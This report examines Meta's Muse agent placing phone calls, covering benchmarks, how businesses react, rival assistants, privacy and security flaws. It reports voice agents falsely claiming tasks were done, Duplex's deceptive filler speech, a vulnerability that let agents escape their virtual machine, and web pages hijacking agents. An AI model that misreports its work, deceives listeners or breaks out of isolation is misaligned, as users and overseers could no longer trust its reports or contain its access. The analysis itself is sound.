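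No published account appears to establish whether people make any of the calls in the November release. Keverenge describes the calls as AI-powered and doesn't mention human callers. This is only weak evidence that people make none of them, because Meta's public posts in September didn't mention human callers either, even though contractors were making calls for employees that same week.

There are better reasons to think that software now makes all or nearly all of the calls. Meta said it had withdrawn the human callers, and 何, writing about the November release, also describes them as part of the early tests. Roberts promised disclosures before any public release, and neither Keverenge nor 何 reports any disclosure. If people were making the calls, Meta would be breaking a promise it had made to Reuters only seven weeks earlier.

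Meta also probably couldn't afford to have people make calls for every subscriber who wants to avoid waiting on hold. If a contractor cost $10 an hour, a half-hour call would cost $5, and four such calls a month would use up the entire $20 that a Power subscriber pays. Meta could, however, afford to use people for a few difficult calls.

The vice president withdrew the feature only "for now", and the businesses that hung up on Muse in September may well still hang up on it. Meta could have kept a small team for calls that the AI fails to complete.

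A subscriber who wants to know whether a person made a call could start with the transcript, which should show how the caller introduced itself. Asking Muse is less reliable, because a language model doesn't necessarily receive information about what happens to a request after handing it over.

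## How well do the calls work, and how do businesses respond?

Meta has not published a success rate for calls made by Muse's AI, and no independent hands-on test seems to have appeared since the November release. The best-documented accounts of individual calls come from Meta's staff, and these accounts conflict. Tests of comparable voice agents suggest that the best ones now complete most simple errands if the other person cooperates. But some businesses hang up on AI callers, and others refuse to deal with agents or answer the phone with their own AI.

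### Accounts of real calls

The most favourable account comes from Ravid Shwartz Ziv, the Meta researcher whose customer service problem Muse solved in September. He wrote that it "worked great!" in the post that Koebler quotes. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single call, Shwartz Ziv works for Meta, and a contractor may have made the call. Koebler notes that ordinary users have also posted about their calls, but people choose which calls to post about, so even many posts wouldn't give a success rate.

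The least favourable account also comes from a Meta employee, the man whose insurance company kept hanging up on Muse. His complaint seems more reliable, because he made it to colleagues and had nothing to gain from making the product look bad. Paul also reports that several users had problems with their calls. But his complaint doesn't show whether Muse could have dealt with the insurer, because the insurer hung up too early. It also dates from September, so Meta has had time to improve the feature.

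Journalists have tested Muse, but not its calls. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* describes a trial at the launch, two months before the general release of calls, in which Muse struggled with all three basic errands. PYMNTS blamed the setup and checkout rather than the AI's reasoning. The user had to share credentials through a secure link and connect apps one by one, and the checkout still failed. A phone call would avoid most of these obstacles, because a pizzeria doesn't ask callers to log in, but the order would still have to be paid for.

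### How voice agents do in tests

Researchers have tested other companies' voice agents much more thoroughly. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 customer service tasks: 114 for a shop, 114 for a telecom company and 50 for an airline. The agent played the employee, while a language model wrote the customer's lines and a speech synthesiser read them aloud. In one task, the customer wanted to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and correct an address in the same call. An agent passed only if it gave the customer the necessary information and left the company's database in the right state.

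The researchers ran the tasks under two conditions, both with telephone-quality sound. In the clean condition, customers had American accents, never interrupted and called from somewhere quiet. In the realistic condition, they had a range of accents, coughed, talked over the agent and sometimes spoke to someone else in the room. Traffic or chatter played in the background, and bits of the audio dropped out.

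| System | Clean calls | Realistic calls |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's voice agent | 51% | 38% |
| OpenAI's voice agent | 49% | 35% |
| Google's voice agent | 31% | 26% |
| GPT-5, working in text | 85% | |

Even on clean calls, the best voice agent scored 34 percentage points below GPT-5, a text model that had time to reason before replying. To find out what made realistic calls harder, Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the shop tasks. Accents lowered the average score by 10 points, interruptions and similar behaviour by 7, and noise by 4. Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent from 48% to 30%, but Google's by only a point. The accents were synthetic, so these figures are a rough guide, but an agent that phones businesses all over the United States will encounter many accents.

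Two people then examined 91 failed calls and blamed the agent for most of the failures and the simulated customer for the rest. The most common obstacle was checking the customer's identity, because agents misheard names and email addresses even when the customer spelled them out. Agents also made reasoning mistakes, such as completing one part of a request and forgetting the others. One told a customer it had updated a shipping address when it had not.

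These scores are out of date. The researchers tested three voice models, two released in December 2025 and one in February 2026. Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, a post by the company behind the test, reports that the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026. Most of the rise came in about two months, when xAI released a voice model that could reason. By mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* listed a model called Phonic 1 at 79.9%, OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 at 74.5% and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. Scores for similar models can vary between testers, but voice agents have closed most of the gap to the 85% that text models achieved.

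In a harder test, *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) put five commercial voice systems through 3,825 simulated conversations about banking, insurance, travel, healthcare, deliveries and finding the way through a city on foot. The best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, completed 49% of its tasks at the first attempt. The same model scored 67% in Sierra's account of τ-Voice.

Success rates varied widely with the subject of the call. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 67% of the travel tasks but only 20% of the banking ones. Across all systems, the agents misheard about one in six of the details customers read out to prove their identity. Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic took turns in conversation fairly well but completed only about 1% of its tasks.

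### Results with real people

Agents do much better on simple errands with real people. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) reports on live conversations between paid participants and voice agents. In 15 of the scenarios, the agent had to carry out a request, such as an order for takeaway food. The best agent completed the request in 94.7% of these conversations. In November, Grok Voice 3.0 led the same measure with 94.8%, compared with its 71.6% on τ-Voice, where the tasks are longer and more complicated.

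The agent participants liked best in August, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, completed only 74.6% of requests. Artificial Analysis found that in some conversations the agent sounded as though it had done what the person asked when it had not. This matters for Muse's users because they aren't on the line and rely on a summary. Asking the restaurant to confirm a booking by text or email would be a sensible precaution.

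These tests differ somewhat from what Muse does, because the agents played the employee who answers, while Muse plays the customer who calls. That should make some things easier for Muse. It already has its user's name and policy number, so it has to say them clearly rather than make them out over a bad line. But it still has to understand prices, times and confirmation numbers, and it has to get an employee to make any changes in the booking system.

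The tests are also easier than real calls in that everyone stays on the line. Both simulations used customers who were more patient than real ones, and Artificial Analysis left out conversations in which participants departed from their instructions. None of the agents had to wait on hold or persuade a busy receptionist to talk to a machine.

Meta's models are not on the leaderboard, so Muse could be better or worse than the agents there. Booking a table is more like the live errands than like a banking dispute. If Muse is about as good as its competitors, it probably completes roughly nine in ten simple bookings once a cooperative person has answered, and a noticeably smaller share of the complicated calls to insurers and cable companies that people most want to avoid.

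### Why the success rate matters

Failures add up when a task depends on several calls. Suppose someone moving house asks Muse to book a van, reserve the lift in the new building, and arrange electricity, internet and insurance. The move needs all five calls to succeed. If each call has the same chance of success, and one failure doesn't make another more or less likely, the chance that all five succeed is the chance for one call raised to the fifth power.

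At a 97% success rate, which is within the range Meta reported for human callers, all five calls would succeed about 86% of the time. If the AI's rate were 80%, which is only an assumption, that would fall to about 33%.

| Success rate per call | All five succeed | All five succeed if Muse retries each failed call once |
|---|---|---|
| 97% (within the human range) | 86% | More than 99% |
| 90% (assumed) | 59% | 95% |
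| 80% (assumed) | 33% | 82% |
| 60% (assumed) | 8% | 42% |

Trying again would therefore help a great deal. Muse can do so because Meta's help page allows up to 20 calls a day, according to *UK Restaurants Push Back on AI Booking Bots After Meta's Muse Launch* (Kowalski, 2026).

But the last column is too optimistic. Muse can only retry a call if it detects the failure, which is easy after a hang-up but not after a host says "ok" and writes nothing down. Failures also tend to repeat. An insurer that hangs up on AI once will probably do it again. In Bhosale and colleagues' results, GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 43% of its tasks at the first attempt. If its failures had been random, it would have completed 82% of tasks at least once in three attempts. It completed only 66%, because it kept failing the same tasks.

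Failed calls matter much less for some tasks. If Muse calls five contractors and each call has an 80% chance of getting a quote, a user who wants at least three quotes will get them about 94% of the time. For such tasks, an agent that often fails could still save its user an afternoon of phone calls.

### Why businesses hang up

Сизов writes that many businesses and receptionists hang up on AI agents as soon as they realise the caller isn't human. He links to a PYMNTS report about Meta's human callers, so the claim may come from the same internal posts from September. Hang-ups do happen, but no survey seems to have measured how often.

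The most obvious reason businesses hang up is that the calls resemble robocalls, such as the automated calls that sell car warranties. People who answer business phones learn to recognise a synthetic voice, or a short silence after "hello", and hang up. An agent calling for a real customer therefore has only a few seconds to show that it's different. Paul mentions businesses' reluctance to take such calls as an obstacle for AI companies in general.

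Fraud is probably another reason, especially for insurers and banks. Before discussing a claim, an employee has to be sure that the caller is entitled to hear about it. A thief might know a customer's date of birth and policy number, and the employee can't easily check that an artificial voice speaks for the customer. Refusing the call is the safe choice for an employee who would be blamed for a fraud.

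Small businesses may object to the use of their time. Dave Strauss, a co-owner of the London restaurant Bouchon Racine, answers the phone himself every day from 11 am to take bookings. Faisal (2026), in *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants*, reports that Strauss recently took a call from a very realistic voice that seemed slightly off. He asked whether it was a bot, and it replied, "Yes this is an AI booking process." Strauss argued with it and told it never to call again, but found this unsatisfying because it didn't argue back.

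Faisal and others link the story to Muse, which Meta launched in the UK in late November. Kowalski notes that nobody has confirmed that the caller was Muse. It probably wasn't, because Meta announced the calling feature only for US businesses. The story is better evidence of how a restaurateur reacts to an AI caller than of Muse itself. It also shows that a realistic voice doesn't guarantee cooperation, since Strauss became hostile only after the caller answered his question honestly.

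Сизов expects staff to find it harder to tell AI callers from people as synthetic voices improve. Fewer calls should then end in the first few seconds. Better voices won't help an agent that says it is an AI, and staff who discover halfway through a call that the caller is a machine may be angrier than those who knew from the start.

### Refusing agents, or answering with AI

Some businesses have tried to keep agents out altogether. Faisal says the booking service Resy banned bots after agents swarmed restaurants on its platform. Resy threatens to delete the accounts of people who use agents.

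Restaurants in several places have complained about AI agents. *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that British restaurants are struggling to manage automated requests, and describes the assistants as a new intermediary between restaurants and their customers. In San Francisco, Barmann (2026) wondered in *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts* whether people booking by hand could still get a table at a popular restaurant. He wrote this two days before Meta opened calls to all paying subscribers.

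According to Faisal, some British owners are responding by going back to the telephone. This makes sense as a defence against software that books tables online, because each call takes a minute or two of someone's time and the owner can ask the caller questions. But an agent that makes calls gets around this defence, and restaurant staff then have to spend time on requests that a website used to handle.

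Other restaurants use AI to answer the phone. HospoHub's *AI for Missed Restaurant Calls* (2026) compares nine products that take bookings or orders by phone, answer questions about opening hours and the menu, and pass difficult calls to staff. Yelp Host starts at $249 a month, and Slang AI starts at $399 a month for each location. Restaurants buy these products mainly to catch calls that nobody has time to answer during service, rather than to protect themselves against AI callers. The products also remove the main reason to hang up on Muse, since no employee has to stop work to talk to it.

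If Muse called an AI receptionist to book a table, one program would turn text or data into speech and the other would turn it back, with a chance of error at each step. A written message would be quicker and more accurate.

Meta already sells a Business Agent that answers customers and books appointments on WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger. De Boer reports in *Meta's New AI Wants to Run Your Entire Business Operations* that more than a million businesses use it. If Muse could deal with these agents directly, it would not need to phone those businesses. The calls would then matter most for businesses without an agent.

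### Who pays for the waiting?

Muse's calls save users time, but may do so partly by taking up businesses' time. The blog post *Google’s “Talk to a Live Rep” Is a Wake-Up Call* describes this problem with a similar Google feature. If AI does the waiting, a 25-minute hold no longer feels like 25 minutes to the customer, but the company still has the same queue and needs as many staff. The number of abandoned calls may even fall, because software doesn't hang up as people do, and managers who watch that number could think the service had improved.

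The callers who give up also keep the queue short. A company might receive 100 calls an hour and be able to answer only 80, while 20 callers an hour hang up. If AI agents made all the calls and never hung up, the queue would grow by 20 calls every hour. After three hours, 60 callers would be waiting, and a new caller would wait 45 minutes. That wouldn't be a problem for agents, but anyone who phoned in person would have to wait just as long. People who can't afford an agent, or don't want one, could get worse service than they do now.

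The obvious reply is that businesses created the queues. A company that employs too few people to answer its phones saves on wages while its customers wait. Сизов describes years of complicated phone menus and long waits for a representative who may only transfer the call to another department. The 20 callers who gave up each hour presumably still had a problem with their bill. If an agent waits on customers' behalf, the company has to do work it had been avoiding. It could shorten the queue by hiring more staff, or by letting customers cancel contracts online so that they don't need Muse to call.

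This reply seems right for insurers and cable companies, but it is much weaker for small businesses. Strauss has no phone menu and answers the phone himself. A plumber may also have no one else to take calls.

Agents will also make calls that people wouldn't have bothered to make themselves. Someone who wants a bathroom retiled might phone three tilers, but Muse could call 20 in a day. If each call takes ten minutes, the tilers together spend more than three hours on the phone, and 19 of them get no work. The customer spends about a minute typing the request and may save some money.

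## How does Muse compare with other assistants that make calls?

Muse's closest rival is Call for Me, a Google feature that uses Gemini to phone businesses from a Pixel owner's number. Muse works on far more devices, but Call for Me lets the user follow the call live and take it over. Grok Bot, Claude and Instinct can also place calls, though how their calls work is less well documented. Google has been working on such calls the longest, starting with Duplex.

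### Google Duplex

At its developer conference in May 2018, Google played recordings of Duplex phoning a hair salon and a restaurant to make bookings. The demonstration stunned the crowd, according to PhoneArena's *Google's "Ask for Me" is ready to call some stores for you*. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the people who answered gave no sign of knowing they were talking to software.

Critics objected, including the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who called it horrifying that Google had added hesitations to Duplex's speech to deceive the person on the line. Google said within days that it would build disclosure into the product, and in later calls Duplex introduced itself as an automated service.

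Duplex also needed a lot of human help. Google told *The New York Times* in 2019 that a person started about 25% of Duplex's calls and stepped in on about 15% of the calls that the software had started. People therefore took part in roughly 36% of all calls (25% plus 15% of the remaining 75%), a year after the demonstration and for a task as narrow as booking a table. *Google's Gemini Can Call Businesses And Wait On Hold* (Lilly, 2026) suggests that Duplex was ahead of its time and notes that language models have improved a lot since.

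Google kept the technology and used it for a simpler task. In an experiment called Ask for Me, a user searched for something like "oil change", and Google phoned local businesses to ask about prices and availability. The experiment covered only car repair shops and nail salons at first, according to TechRadar's *Google’s incredibly lifelike AI can now call businesses for you*. PhoneArena quotes a Google executive who described a version of the service as Gemini "with Duplex tech", and reports that it would identify itself as an AI from Google.

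### Free calls from Google Search

Google now makes calls like these at no charge. A user can search for a toy or an electronic device "near me", ask Google to check whether it is in stock, and answer a few questions about what they want. Google then phones nearby shops (Google, 2025). It can also book appointments and ask restaurants about wait times for a table, according to a Google help page. The service covers the United States except Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska.

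Google's free service competes strongly with Muse's $20 subscription for the simplest tasks, such as finding out which shop has a particular pushchair in stock. But it handles only a fixed set of requests, so it can't help with cancelling a contract or disputing a cable bill.

Google's free service may also be easier on businesses. Google limits how often it calls for the same information, avoids calling late at night or early in the morning, and lets employees opt out by saying "Please stop calling my business". If ten people ask about the same pushchair, Google could presumably call the shop once and tell all ten, while separate agents for each person would probably make ten calls.

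### Call for Me on Pixel phones

Google released Call for Me on 24 September 2026, eight days after Meta announced its wider public test of Muse's calls. *Google's new Call for Me feature does exactly what it sounds like* (Oberoi, 2026) describes, for example, a user who has ordered one pizza and wants another. The user tells Gemini, which phones the restaurant to change the order.

At first, users needed a Pixel 11, a paid Gemini subscription and the test version of Google's phone app to have Gemini make calls. On 10 November, two days before Meta's general release, Google extended the calls to the Pixel 10, according to AndroidGuys' *Google's November 2026 Pixel Drop Brings Smarter Gemini Features* (2026). The calls are available in English in the United States, and Gemini can use them to manage reservations, check stock or ask a shop to hold an item. It is unclear whether users still need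 a paid plan.

Call for Me builds on two older Pixel features that help with calls people make themselves. Google's *Learn about Call Assist on your Pixel phone* describes both. Direct My Call shows a phone menu as buttons on the screen, and Hold for Me is the hold-waiting feature mentioned earlier. Oberoi reports that Gemini uses Direct My Call to get through menus and Hold for Me to wait on hold.

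Google has also called some businesses just to map their phone menus. Gemini may therefore have the key presses it needs before it dials, while an agent without such a map has to work them out as the menu plays.

When a person answers, Gemini says it is an AI assistant calling for the user. The user can read a live transcript and take over at any point. *Pixel 11 Owners Get Gemini Business Calling* (Chen, 2026) adds that Gemini tells the business it is recording the call, that businesses can opt out, and that Gemini won't make payments or share sensitive health information. These added details are less certain than the rest because they come from a small news site.

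If Chen is right, Gemini can ask a health insurer about its opening hours, but the user has to step in to discuss a claim. Meta advertises Muse for calls to insurers, so Muse may be able to handle more of the call without the user, though an insurer may refuse to discuss a claim with it.

### Grok Bot, Instinct and Claude

Grok Bot is an agent from SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. According to Keverenge, it can call US businesses and also private individuals who have consented. iPhone in Canada's *xAI Debuts ‘Grok Bot’ AI Teammates You Can Give Real Work To* (2026) reported that the August test release was open to subscribers on SuperGrok Heavy and two plans from Cursor, a coding product. It ran on Mac, Windows, Linux and iOS, with an Android version to follow. These terms may well have changed since.

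Calls to individuals would allow new uses, such as asking six friends which evening suits them for dinner. Google seems to be considering such calls too. *Forget booking restaurant reservations* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) describes signs that Gemini may soon phone a user's contacts to pass on information or bring back answers.

Genspark's *Beyond Business, AI Now Calls Personal Phones* announced the same ability for an earlier product, also called Call for Me. The company's examples included reminding a clinic's patient about an appointment and delivering a sensitive message. The reminder seems useful, but the sensitive message is harder to defend, since most people would rather hear bad news from the person who has it.

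It is not clear how much of Grok Bot's calling is built in. There is at least one add-on for making calls, SpaceXAI's *PhoneZero Operator*, which a third-party user made. It guides the owner through accounts with Telnyx, a telephone provider, as well as identity checks, billing and the wording the caller uses to say it is an AI. It then waits for an explicit yes before placing a call.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has no built-in calling feature for consumers. It places calls through connectors to other companies' services, and Keverenge gives AgentPhone as an example. Instinct makes calls through a service called Concierge. Meta used the same word for its human callers, but the name alone doesn't show whether people make any of Instinct's calls.

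Keverenge leaves OpenAI out of the comparison, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT has a similar feature. OpenAI has the speech technology, since its GPT-Live model made the fewest errors in the freight negotiations described earlier.

| Assistant | Price | Availability | Whom it may call | Number the recipient sees | Can the user listen or take over? | Does it say it is an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
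| Muse | From $20 a month | US; app, web, WhatsApp | US businesses | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently did in September; unknown now |
| Gemini's Call for Me | Paid Gemini plan at launch; unknown now | US, in English; Pixel 10 and 11 | Businesses | The user's own | Yes, with a live transcript | Yes |
| Google Search and Maps | Free | US except five states | Local businesses | Unknown | Unknown | Yes |
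| Grok Bot | SuperGrok Heavy or certain Cursor plans in August | Computers and iOS in August | US businesses, consenting individuals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Instinct's Concierge | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude with AgentPhone | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Muse with Bland | $2 of free credits, or $19.99 a month after a $9.99 first month | Muse users who open a Bland account | US and Canadian numbers on the paid plan | A shared Bland number, or Muse's own on the paid plan | Transcript after the call; otherwise unknown | Unknown |

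The entry on whether Muse says it is an AI is based on the incident in which the Meta employee's insurer hung up after hearing that the caller was an AI. The incident doesn't show whether Muse volunteered that information.

### Calling from the user's phone or from the cloud

Gemini calls from the user's own number. Muse runs in Meta's cloud, so its calls presumably come from a number that Meta controls, although Meta may have found a way to display the user's number.

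Calling from the user's own number has some advantages. A hairdresser may recognise a regular customer's number and pick up, whereas a call from an unfamiliar number looks like a robocall. An insurer's phone system may match the number to a policy, and a restaurant that rings back about a booking reaches the user.

But when an assistant calls from the user's own number, the user also takes the blame for what it does. Dave Strauss, the London restaurateur, told an AI caller never to ring again. If the AI had used a diner's number and Strauss had blocked it, the diner could no longer have phoned to book a table. Someone whose assistant called 20 tilers from their own phone would also have given them all that number, and might get calls about the job for weeks.

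Users can step in more easily with Call for Me because the call is already on their phone. If the restaurant asks for a deposit of $25 a head, a Pixel owner following the transcript can join the call, agree and read out a card number. They can also join if an insurer insists on speaking to the policyholder. An agent in the cloud could offer this too, by ringing the user and connecting the two calls, but Meta doesn't seem to have announced such a feature.

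The option to take over a call is most useful when the assistant waits on hold and the user is free to talk to the representative. Someone in a meeting can't take over, and someone who has to watch a transcript for 40 minutes in case the representative asks a question hasn't saved much time.

Many more people can use Muse, since most Americans don't own a recent Pixel and subscribers can use an iPhone, a laptop or WhatsApp to ask Muse to make a call. Because Muse's calls run in the cloud, they can continue if the user's battery dies or they get on a plane. With Call for Me, the phone presumably has to stay on and in range, and a long hold may tie up the line.

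Saying "I'm an AI" at the start is a separate choice from where the call comes from, and some businesses will hang up when they hear it. Google can take that risk more easily than a startup could, because businesses have had years of automated calls from Google, and those that dislike them can opt out. An employee may therefore give Gemini a few more seconds than an AI they have never heard of. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have compared how often businesses hang up on each assistant.

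### Adding a calling service to Muse

Muse can connect to Bland, an outside calling service, much as Claude uses connectors. Bland's instructions are undated, so they don't show whether people used the service before Meta's own feature became widely available in November. Bland would have been most useful before that, but it still does some things that the built-in feature apparently can't.

A user who already has a Bland account can connect it to Muse by copying an API key, a long password that lets one program use another, into Muse's secure prompt. Otherwise, Muse can try to set itself up. It shows the user a link and a short code, the user signs in and approves the request, and Muse collects the key. The user can cancel the key later.

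Muse can't pay for the plan, so its user has to enter a card. According to Bland, Grok Bot can pay with a payment token from a service called Link if the user passes on a code sent by text message and approves the first month.

Bland doesn't list a paid Muse subscription among its requirements, so people on the free version of Muse can apparently make calls through Bland. Its yearly price comes to $12.50 a month, which is $90 a year less than Meta's Power plan. That is a decent saving for anyone who wants calls but doesn't need more tokens, though they would have to trust a second company with the details of each call.

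The free credits are enough to try the service, but Muse can't use them to send texts, and its calls may fail if a business has blocked the shared number because of someone else's calls.

The paid plan allows up to 100 texts a day. It covers Canadian numbers as well as American ones, so Muse could phone a hotel in Toronto, which Meta's own feature doesn't allow. Muse can also receive calls on the plan's US number, so a restaurant can call back if a table opens up.

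## What happens to personal information when Muse makes a call?

The business hears whatever Muse says on a call and can write it down or record it. Meta protects the data that users store with Muse through measures such as a separate virtual computer for each user and hidden passwords, but these do much less to protect information that Muse shares on a call. Meta doesn't seem to have published any rules on what Muse may say during a call or how long it keeps the transcripts.

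### One call to an insurer

Suppose a subscriber asks Muse to find out why her car insurer rejected a claim for a cracked windscreen. She gives it the rejection letter, which contains her policy number, and Muse may already have her date of birth from an earlier conversation. If she has connected her email and calendar, Muse can also look up information the insurer doesn't need, such as a medical appointment on the day of the damage.

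Muse keeps this information on the subscriber's virtual machine in Meta's cloud, but its language model runs elsewhere. XenoSpectrum's *MetaのAI「Muse」は一人1台のクラウドPCで動く* (2026), a Japanese analysis of Muse's design, says that Muse sends the model the data it needs through a dedicated channel. Meta's technical account, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026), says that only limited data leaves the virtual machine, either for the model or to measure the software's performance.

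During the call, the insurer's employee asks for the policy number and date of birth, and Muse reads them out. The employee types notes, and the insurer may record the conversation. The transcript and summary the user receives may include the employee's name and anything else she said.

| Information | Who can hold it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The letter, date of birth and other memories | Meta, on the user's virtual machine and in backups | Apparently until the user deletes them; unknown for backups |
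| Data sent to the language model | Meta | Unknown |
| What Muse tells the insurer | The insurer, and any company that records its calls | The insurer decides |
| Transcript and summary | The user and Meta, and Bland if Muse calls through its service | Unknown |
| Muse's own sound recording, if it makes one | Meta | Unknown |
| Number dialled, time and length of the call | Meta, the telephone provider and the insurer | Unknown |

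XenoSpectrum reports that users can view, edit and download the files and memories on their virtual machine, and can tell Muse to forget particular things. These controls don't affect the insurer's notes.

Meta's rules for its smart glasses give a rough idea of how long it might keep a transcript of a Muse call. Its *AI GLASSES LEGAL* allows the company to store voice transcripts and recordings for up to a year unless the user deletes them sooner. According to Google's *Learn how Hold for Me & Direct My Call keeps your data secure*, Google doesn't receive the audio or transcript from its hold-waiting feature unless the user shares it. Meta could hardly make the same promise about Muse, because Muse does its work in Meta's cloud.

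Users can also opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, though it is unclear whether a phone transcript counts as an interaction. The insurer's employee may have a right to refuse a recording, but she has no setting to opt out of training.

### What Muse Secure VM protects

Meta gives each user an isolated virtual machine, which it calls Muse Secure VM. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and one physical server can run many of them.

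Each virtual machine also has what Sheasha describes as two isolated security domains. One contains the agent, the user's files and the tools the agent runs. The other contains the stored passwords and Sentinel, the program that checks outgoing actions. If a malicious web page took over the agent, it still shouldn't be able to read the passwords or switch Sentinel off.

Muse can use a password or access key without receiving it. Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that the agent prepares a request to a connected service, and Sentinel inserts the real credential as the request leaves the virtual machine.

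This arrangement suits a connected app much better than a phone call. When an employee asks for a policy number, software has to say it, and if the language model composes the sentence, the number has to be in the model's input. In a cascade, developers could avoid this by having the model write a placeholder, which another program replaces with the real digits just before the synthesiser reads them. If a phone menu requires the number, the telephone software could send the tones without passing the digits to the model. Meta hasn't said that Muse does either.

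Memories have less protection than passwords. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, James (2026) describes asking Muse to collect every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. The archive was 6.8 GB when unpacked and included memory files and the agent's logs. James had asked for his own data, so this was not a leak, but it shows that the agent can read its memories freely. If a birth date is stored there, the agent could say it during a phone call.

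### Does Sentinel check what Muse says?

Sentinel asks users for permission only if they haven't already allowed that kind of action, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Axios reports that users can also limit a permission to a particular service, transaction or period of time. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* adds that Sentinel treats reading data separately from changing it.

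When a user approves a call to her insurer before Muse dials, she has agreed to who it will call and perhaps why, but not to whether it may mention her medical appointment during the call.

Meta's general statements could be read as a broader promise than this. Sheasha writes that every interaction with the outside world runs through Sentinel, which would seem to include call audio, but Sentinel could let the audio through without checking the words. His post also dates from 8 September, about a week before Meta began testing calls with the public. Meta does not seem to have said since then whether Sentinel checks individual sentences.

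Another part of Muse may be better able to check its replies. Sheasha describes a separate set of models that inspect the main language model's inputs and outputs, partly to catch attempts to manipulate it. If calls use the same main model, these separate models could check each reply before Muse speaks. They would probably be better at catching a dangerous reply than one that shares unnecessary information, because what an insurer needs to know depends on the claim.

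It would be better to settle before the call which details Muse may give, because asking the user to approve each sentence wouldn't work. It would cause delays, and Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start to do so reflexively. For the windscreen claim, the list of permitted details might be the user's name, date of birth, policy number and claim number. Software could compare each reply with that list almost instantly and block any other stored number or address. Without such a feature, users can still put the list in their request, though a language model won't always follow it.

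### Can Meta see the data?

Meta's policy forbids it to look inside users' virtual machines, but it is technically able to. SiliconANGLE reports that David Singleton, a vice president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, acknowledged this to WIRED, and TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* (2026) gives the same account. A transcript on the virtual machine therefore stays private from Meta only as long as Meta follows its policy. Despite the policy, contractors learned what some employees had asked Muse to do in September, because Meta gave them the requests.

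In its launch statement, Meta promised a stronger version, called Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds. According to SiliconANGLE, it would run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that even the server's owner can't read. Columbus still described it as a plan on 22 September, and Meta doesn't seem to have released it by early December.

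Confidential VM could protect a transcript after the call, but it couldn't hide the call from the insurer or the phone companies that carry it. Meta would also have to protect any data sent from the virtual machine to the language model. Otherwise, Meta could in principle read that data once it reached the model.

Meta earns most of its money from advertising, but says it doesn't share Muse conversations or the data on a user's virtual machine with its ad systems. The Next Web points out that Meta could revoke this policy, and that nothing in the system itself will enforce it until Meta releases the confidential version.

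As worded, the promise should cover a transcript stored on the virtual machine. It is less clear whether the promise covers the phone system's records of which numbers Muse dialled and when. Those records alone can reveal a lot. For example, someone whose agent phones three bankruptcy lawyers in one morning probably has financial problems.

*Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, an analysis by the US privacy group EPIC, is more hostile and treats Muse largely as a way for Meta to collect personal data. It also warns that the word "agent" may suggest a duty to act in the user's best interest, which today's AI agents don't have.

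### Security flaws in Muse

The two best-documented flaws in Muse don't concern phone calls directly, but either could have exposed the data behind them.

The more serious problem affected the separation between users. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found ways an agent could break out of its virtual machine. According to a Meta source, at least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases. An escape can also give access to other users' virtual machines.

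On 27 August, Meta began an urgent effort to strengthen its defences, which lasted several weeks and so apparently continued after the launch on 8 September. The source called the protections "half-baked" and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. That is one anonymous person's view, but in an internal post, three Meta executives confirmed the sudden rise in reported escapes. Koebler notes that such a security push isn't unusual before a major launch. Meta offers outside researchers up to $300,000 for reporting a way out of the virtual machine.

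Patrick Wardle, a security researcher formerly at the National Security Agency, found the other flaw in Muse's Mac app. Malicious software already running on a Mac could steal the credential that controls the user's agent. Wardle used a compromised session to find the location of a linked iPhone, and Meta fixed the app within a day, Columbus reports. The flaw did not defeat the protections in the cloud, but a thief who controlled the agent could presumably have asked it for its transcripts.

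### Identity checks

If Muse calls the wrong number, it may give the user's personal information to a fraudster. Someone who has put a false customer service number on a website can ask for a policy number and date of birth, as an insurer usually does, and collect everything he needs to pass the insurer's identity check. The user can prevent this by giving Muse the number printed on her insurance card.

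Sharing a policy number and date of birth may be unavoidable, but a Social Security number or PIN is far more useful to a thief. Users would be safer keeping those last two out of Muse's memory and calling the insurer themselves if it requires either one.

Some companies text the customer a code and ask the caller to read it out, to confirm that the customer is taking part. Muse's Mac app can read Messages if the user permits it, according to Columbus, and the codes may well arrive there. Muse could then pass the check without the user knowing. If the user refuses Muse access to Messages, the user has to supply the code.

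A better check would prove that the customer had authorised the agent, instead of relying on facts a thief could find out. Forkast reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, started a working group on authentication for agents in April 2026. Such proof would be much easier to send over the internet than to give by voice, so insurers will probably keep asking for birth dates for some time.

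### Listeners who ask for more, or give new orders

Some people who answer the phone will ask for more information than the task requires, often innocently. A receptionist might ask what an appointment is about, or a claims handler might ask where the customer was going when the stone hit the windscreen. A person can decline to discuss it, but an agent trained to be helpful may answer, and what it tells the claims handler could affect the claim.

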